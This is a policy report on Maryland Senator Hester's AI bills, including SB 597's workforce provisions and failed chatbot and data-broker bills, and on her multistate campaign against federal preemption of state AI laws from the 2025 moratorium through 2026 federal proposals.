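SB 597, the bill that deals most directly with AI and jobs, treats AI mainly as an economic opportunity. "Sometimes when we think about AI and jobs, people get worried," Hester said at a hearing in March 2026, according to The Diamondback's *Maryland General Assembly passes bills to boost AI literacy in K-12 schools*. According to the bill's preamble, AI will transform every part of the economy, and Maryland needs trained workers to compete. The preamble also twice cites the federal AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's program for speeding up AI development, and calls for the state to align its strategy with national goals.

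The law creates the Maryland Artificial Intelligence Partnership in the University System of Maryland to coordinate AI projects across the state. The Maryland General Assembly's *Higher Education* (2026) sets out its main tasks:

- The partnership had to write a strategic plan by December 1, 2026, including ways to offer AI training at little or no cost.
- It must open three regional hubs by December 15, 2027, to connect small businesses with AI resources.
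- The university system will match students with state agencies that need help on AI projects.
- An "incubation lab" will help agencies develop and test AI tools, if the university system and the state budget department reach an agreement on it.

SB 597 also extends a state scholarship program for cybersecurity students to students studying AI. Recipients must work in a public-sector job or teach in the state one year for each year of funding.

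Some of these provisions are weaker than the ones Hester proposed. Her original bill set the deadline for the hubs a year earlier and required the state labor department to help establish them. The final law lets the department choose whether to take part.

### Chatbots and data brokers

SB 827 would have addressed consumer protection and product liability for chatbots. Hester introduced it in February 2026 with no co-sponsors, and the Finance Committee heard it on March 12, according to PolicyRisk's *Maryland SB 0827* (2026). It did not leave the committee. Another chatbot bill, Delegate Jason Buckel's HB 952, passed the House and had a Senate hearing, but it also failed when the session ended, Ungovr reports.

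Hester also tried again to regulate data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Her 2025 bill would have required them to register and pay a tax on gross income. SB 616 of 2026 kept the registry but dropped the tax. By March 26, the Finance Committee had held a hearing on it but had not voted, according to the Maryland General Assembly.

The Finance Committee, of which Hester is not a member, also held SB 936 and SB 827. Four of her AI laws, SB 818, SB 141, SB 597 and SB 720, began in the committee where she has a vote. Her seat there probably helped, but the bills also differed in substance. The four laws mostly direct public agencies or punish deception, while the Finance Committee bills would have imposed new duties on businesses.

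### Data centers

The electricity needed to run AI systems has contributed to local energy shortages and higher costs, according to the legislature's analysts. In November 2025, Hester, who now leads the Senate's energy subcommittee, proposed a plan for the state's power supply. She argued that data centers should pay for the electrical load they add and bear the risk that comes with it.

Requiring data centers to pay for their load is separate from requiring them to bear the risk of unrecovered costs. Utilities usually spread the cost of new power lines and other equipment over many years of customers' bills. A data center that pays its full share each month protects other customers while it operates. But if it closes early, or never uses as much power as its developer requested, the utility still has to recover the money it spent. Other customers then pay, unless the developer has already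 committed to cover the cost, for example through minimum payments or an exit fee.

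## Work with other states and opposition to federal preemption

Many of the AI companies that Hester tried to regulate in Maryland do business nationwide. Since 2023 she has worked with officials in other states on common approaches to AI, and in 2025 she began publicly opposing federal attempts to override state AI laws.

### Three interstate groups

Hester joined the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy in 2023, according to the Maryland General Assembly. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a bipartisan organization that serves legislators and their staffs, convenes the task force. That August, NCSL (2023) released a primer on regulating AI, with input from a task force group of 34 legislators and five legislative staff. The primer surveys existing rules and the benefits and risks of AI in fields such as human resources and criminal justice.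 Tabin reported in *NCSL's AI Task Force Expands Its Reach and Scope* (2024) that the task force's later priorities included children's safety on social media.

Since 2024 she has also served on the Southern Regional Education Board (SREB) Commission on Artificial Intelligence in Education. Governor Henry McMaster of South Carolina chairs the commission, which has more than 60 members from 16 states, according to SREB. Eric Ebersole, who sponsored the House version of Hester's AI Ready Schools Act, is another Maryland member. The commission has approved 12 recommendations on using AI in schools and colleges, which each state can apply as it chooses. SREB also offers sample policies and purchasing checklists, two subjects that the Maryland act covers.

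The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group focuses more directly on legislation. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, planned it in 2023, and it grew from about 60 lawmakers to more than 200, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a Washington think tank, organized the meetings, and a steering committee chose the topics. Hester was one of the committee's ten legislators, seven Democrats and three Republicans.

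In December 2024 members of the group published an open letter, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hester signed the letter, as did Republicans from Texas, Kentucky, Alaska and Montana. Two months later the Future of Privacy Forum withdrew from the group, and the lawmakers continued without it. The forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, said opponents of state AI laws had made false claims about the organization, which could damage its reputation for neutrality.

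### Preemption and the 2025 moratorium

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as Congress overriding state laws with national standards. Congress can instead set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it has often done on privacy.

House Republicans included a moratorium on state and local AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, which the House passed in May. The moratorium would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years, with a few exemptions. It set no federal rules in their place.

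Hester told Privacy Daily that states should be "laboratories of innovation" in governing AI (*Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*). The working group was preparing a letter against the moratorium, and she was asking Republicans who had signed the December letter to join. NCSL (2025) also wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, as did a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general that included Maryland's (Maryland Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brown Joins Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment*, 2025).

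### The open letter and the Lawfare article

Hester made her fullest argument against federal preemption with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. They first published it as an open letter in Marcus's newsletter. On May 19, 2025, the legal website Lawfare ran a shorter version, *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees*.

Seven other state legislators, all Democrats, signed the letter. The signers included every Democratic legislator on the working group's 2024 steering committee and none of its Republicans. If this was the letter Hester had sought Republican support for, she did not get that support.

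Hester and Marcus began with public demand for oversight. They cited a poll in which 82 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI, and a Pew Research Center survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. These figures are evidence that people want AI regulated, but not that they want states to do it.

The lack of any federal standard gave opponents of preemption a stronger argument. Under the moratorium, states could not have enforced their AI laws even if AI systems caused measurable harm, such as discrimination in lending. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, likewise said the case for preemption would be better if Congress had passed its own AI legislation. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, but it is a narrow law covering AI-generated sexual images shared without consent.

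Hester and Marcus named laws that would lapse under the moratorium, including election deepfake laws in 20 states and a Colorado law on AI in important decisions about consumers and employees. Hester's 2024 law on state agencies may have been at risk too. In June 2025, 260 state legislators warned Congress that the moratorium would affect state rules on government purchases of technology, according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*.

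But Hester and Marcus exaggerated when they wrote that the measure would undo "literally every bit of state privacy legislation." Many privacy rules apply whether or not a company uses AI. The provision's exemptions also contradict their claim that states could not regulate AI "in any way."

They blamed industry lobbying for the moratorium, quoting a Politico report that OpenAI, Meta, Google, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were urging Washington to rein in state laws. The passage is good evidence that these companies wanted preemption, but weaker evidence that their lobbying led to the moratorium, because they were asking for national rules and the moratorium contained none.

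### The case for the moratorium

The moratorium's supporters were worried about conflicting state laws. By NCSL's count, legislators in at least 45 states had introduced about 550 AI bills in 2025. Most bills fail, but even a few inconsistent laws could be expensive for a company that sells the same software everywhere. It might have to meet several definitions of "high-risk" AI, run different tests for different states and track every amendment. A large company can spread the cost over millions of customers, while a start-up may have to delay its product or avoid some states. A large state with strict rules could also, in practice, set terms for the whole country.

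Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Privacy Daily that a "hodgepodge" of state rules would be a bad outcome and that Congress was responsible for interstate commerce. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the moratorium a stopgap that would give Congress time to act. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argued in Lawfare that a patchwork of laws could hold back American companies in their competition with China.

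The full letter, which Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues published as *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, includes a reply to Frazier and Thierer that the Lawfare version omits. The signers predicted that American and Chinese companies would end up roughly equal, because they build similar models from similar data. They also predicted that trillion-dollar companies could easily absorb the cost of regulation, which does not address the cost to small companies. The signers criticized Frazier and Thierer for not estimating the cost of regulation but gave no estimate either.

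They replied to the objection about a patchwork of state laws by saying that the real choice was between state laws and almost no law. Hester had suggested another solution in 2024, when she said the working group wanted states to "adopt the same standards simultaneously," according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers explore AI benefits, risks at national summit*. Simultaneous adoption would answer the objection if it worked, but states had made little progress toward it by mid-2025. Colorado, Utah, California and Texas had taken separate approaches, and Hester's bill on high-risk AI, SB 936, had failed.

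### The Tenth Amendment

Hester and Marcus's constitutional argument is open to serious doubt. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, which probably covers AI products sold nationwide. When Congress acts within its powers, its laws override conflicting state laws.

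Congress has also restricted states without creating a full set of federal rules. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, used the internet tax moratorium that President Bill Clinton signed in 1998 as a model. Hester and Marcus acknowledged the commerce argument only briefly, predicting "years of lawsuits."

They could have argued more narrowly that the moratorium was invalid under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). In that case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws, and that a valid preemption provision must regulate private parties. The moratorium's text commanded states and set no federal rules for companies. Its defenders could reply that it gave companies a right to operate free of state AI rules. The Court has accepted that reasoning for the federal law that stops states from regulating airline fares.

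### The Senate vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, but the margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz had negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and said it would have passed easily if the other side had not backed out. Rounds still supported the idea but called the final text "simply not workable," according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*.

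Hester welcomed the result. She told Privacy Daily that the moratorium would have affected state laws on privacy, cybersecurity, energy and health care, and called it "a huge risk to consumer safety." She also argued that states respond to their citizens faster than the federal government does. The working group planned to meet the following day to discuss what to do next.

### Federal action since the vote

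That fall, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Congress declined to include it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order cannot repeal state laws, so it relies on lawsuits and funding. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also requires the Commerce Department to identify "burdensome" state laws and ties federal broadband money to states' AI policies, according to The Next Web (2026).

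Federal pressure affected AI bills in several states. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Missouri risked losing $900 million in broadband funding over an AI liability bill, and that a Tennessee bill on the most advanced AI models lost most of its content after the White House intervened.

Hester criticized the administration's approach in the March 2026 interview with Maryland Reporter, saying it was trying to stop states from passing AI laws when Congress had not even passed a data privacy law. On March 20 the White House published a framework urging Congress to adopt federal AI rules. The framework did not itself change the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026).

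The Justice Department's first success came against the Colorado law that Hester and Marcus had defended. The AI company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Because the state had already agreed to a pause, the order is weak evidence of how courts would rule if a state defended its law.

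In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws on AI model development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). States could still enforce generally applicable laws and regulate models after deployment, as StateScoop noted in *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

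On June 16, Hester signed a letter that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped organize against the draft. The signers wrote that the draft would override state protections without a federal framework to replace them. That objection is less clear-cut than it was in 2025, because Jung, a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, describes the draft as creating a nationwide regulatory framework. Most of Hester's AI laws would probably remain in force, since they cover the use of AI by agencies, schools and wrongdoers. Her failed SB 936 is the kind of law the draft targets, because it would have put duties on developers.

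By September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, though the senators had not published its text, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would supply some of the federal rules that Hester found missing in 2025, but its protections against catastrophes would not substitute for state laws on matters such as discrimination or fraud. Congress had not enacted either proposal by early December 2026.

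### Agreement among Republicans

In the same March interview, Hester described a large task force of state legislators on AI and cybersecurity, probably NCSL's. "We are half Republican and half Democrat," she said. She added that all the members agreed that states should have rights and that AI needed regulation, and that they were trying to pass "the same type of bills."

Many Republicans have publicly supported the states' right to regulate AI. Giovanni Capriglione, the Texas representative who wrote that state's AI law, took objections to the moratorium directly to Senator John Cornyn and Cruz's staff. Three letters to Congress also drew large numbers of Republican state legislators:

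| Letter | Target | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The moratorium | 130 | 129 | 1 |
| November 2025 | Preemption in the defense bill | 103 | 176 | 1 |
| June 2026 | The draft Great American AI Act | 98 | 104 | 1 |

The 2025 counts come from MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* and *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, and the 2026 counts come from Massachusetts state senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Hester's fellow Maryland signers in 2026 included two Republicans, Senator Chris West and Delegate Susan McComas. Still, the signers volunteered from among roughly 7,400 state legislators nationwide, so the letters cannot show what most Republicans think.

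Hester's claim about similar bills is less well supported. Legislators could sign the letters without agreeing on what an AI law should require. Capriglione, for example, developed the Texas bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, and changed it in response to concerns in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.
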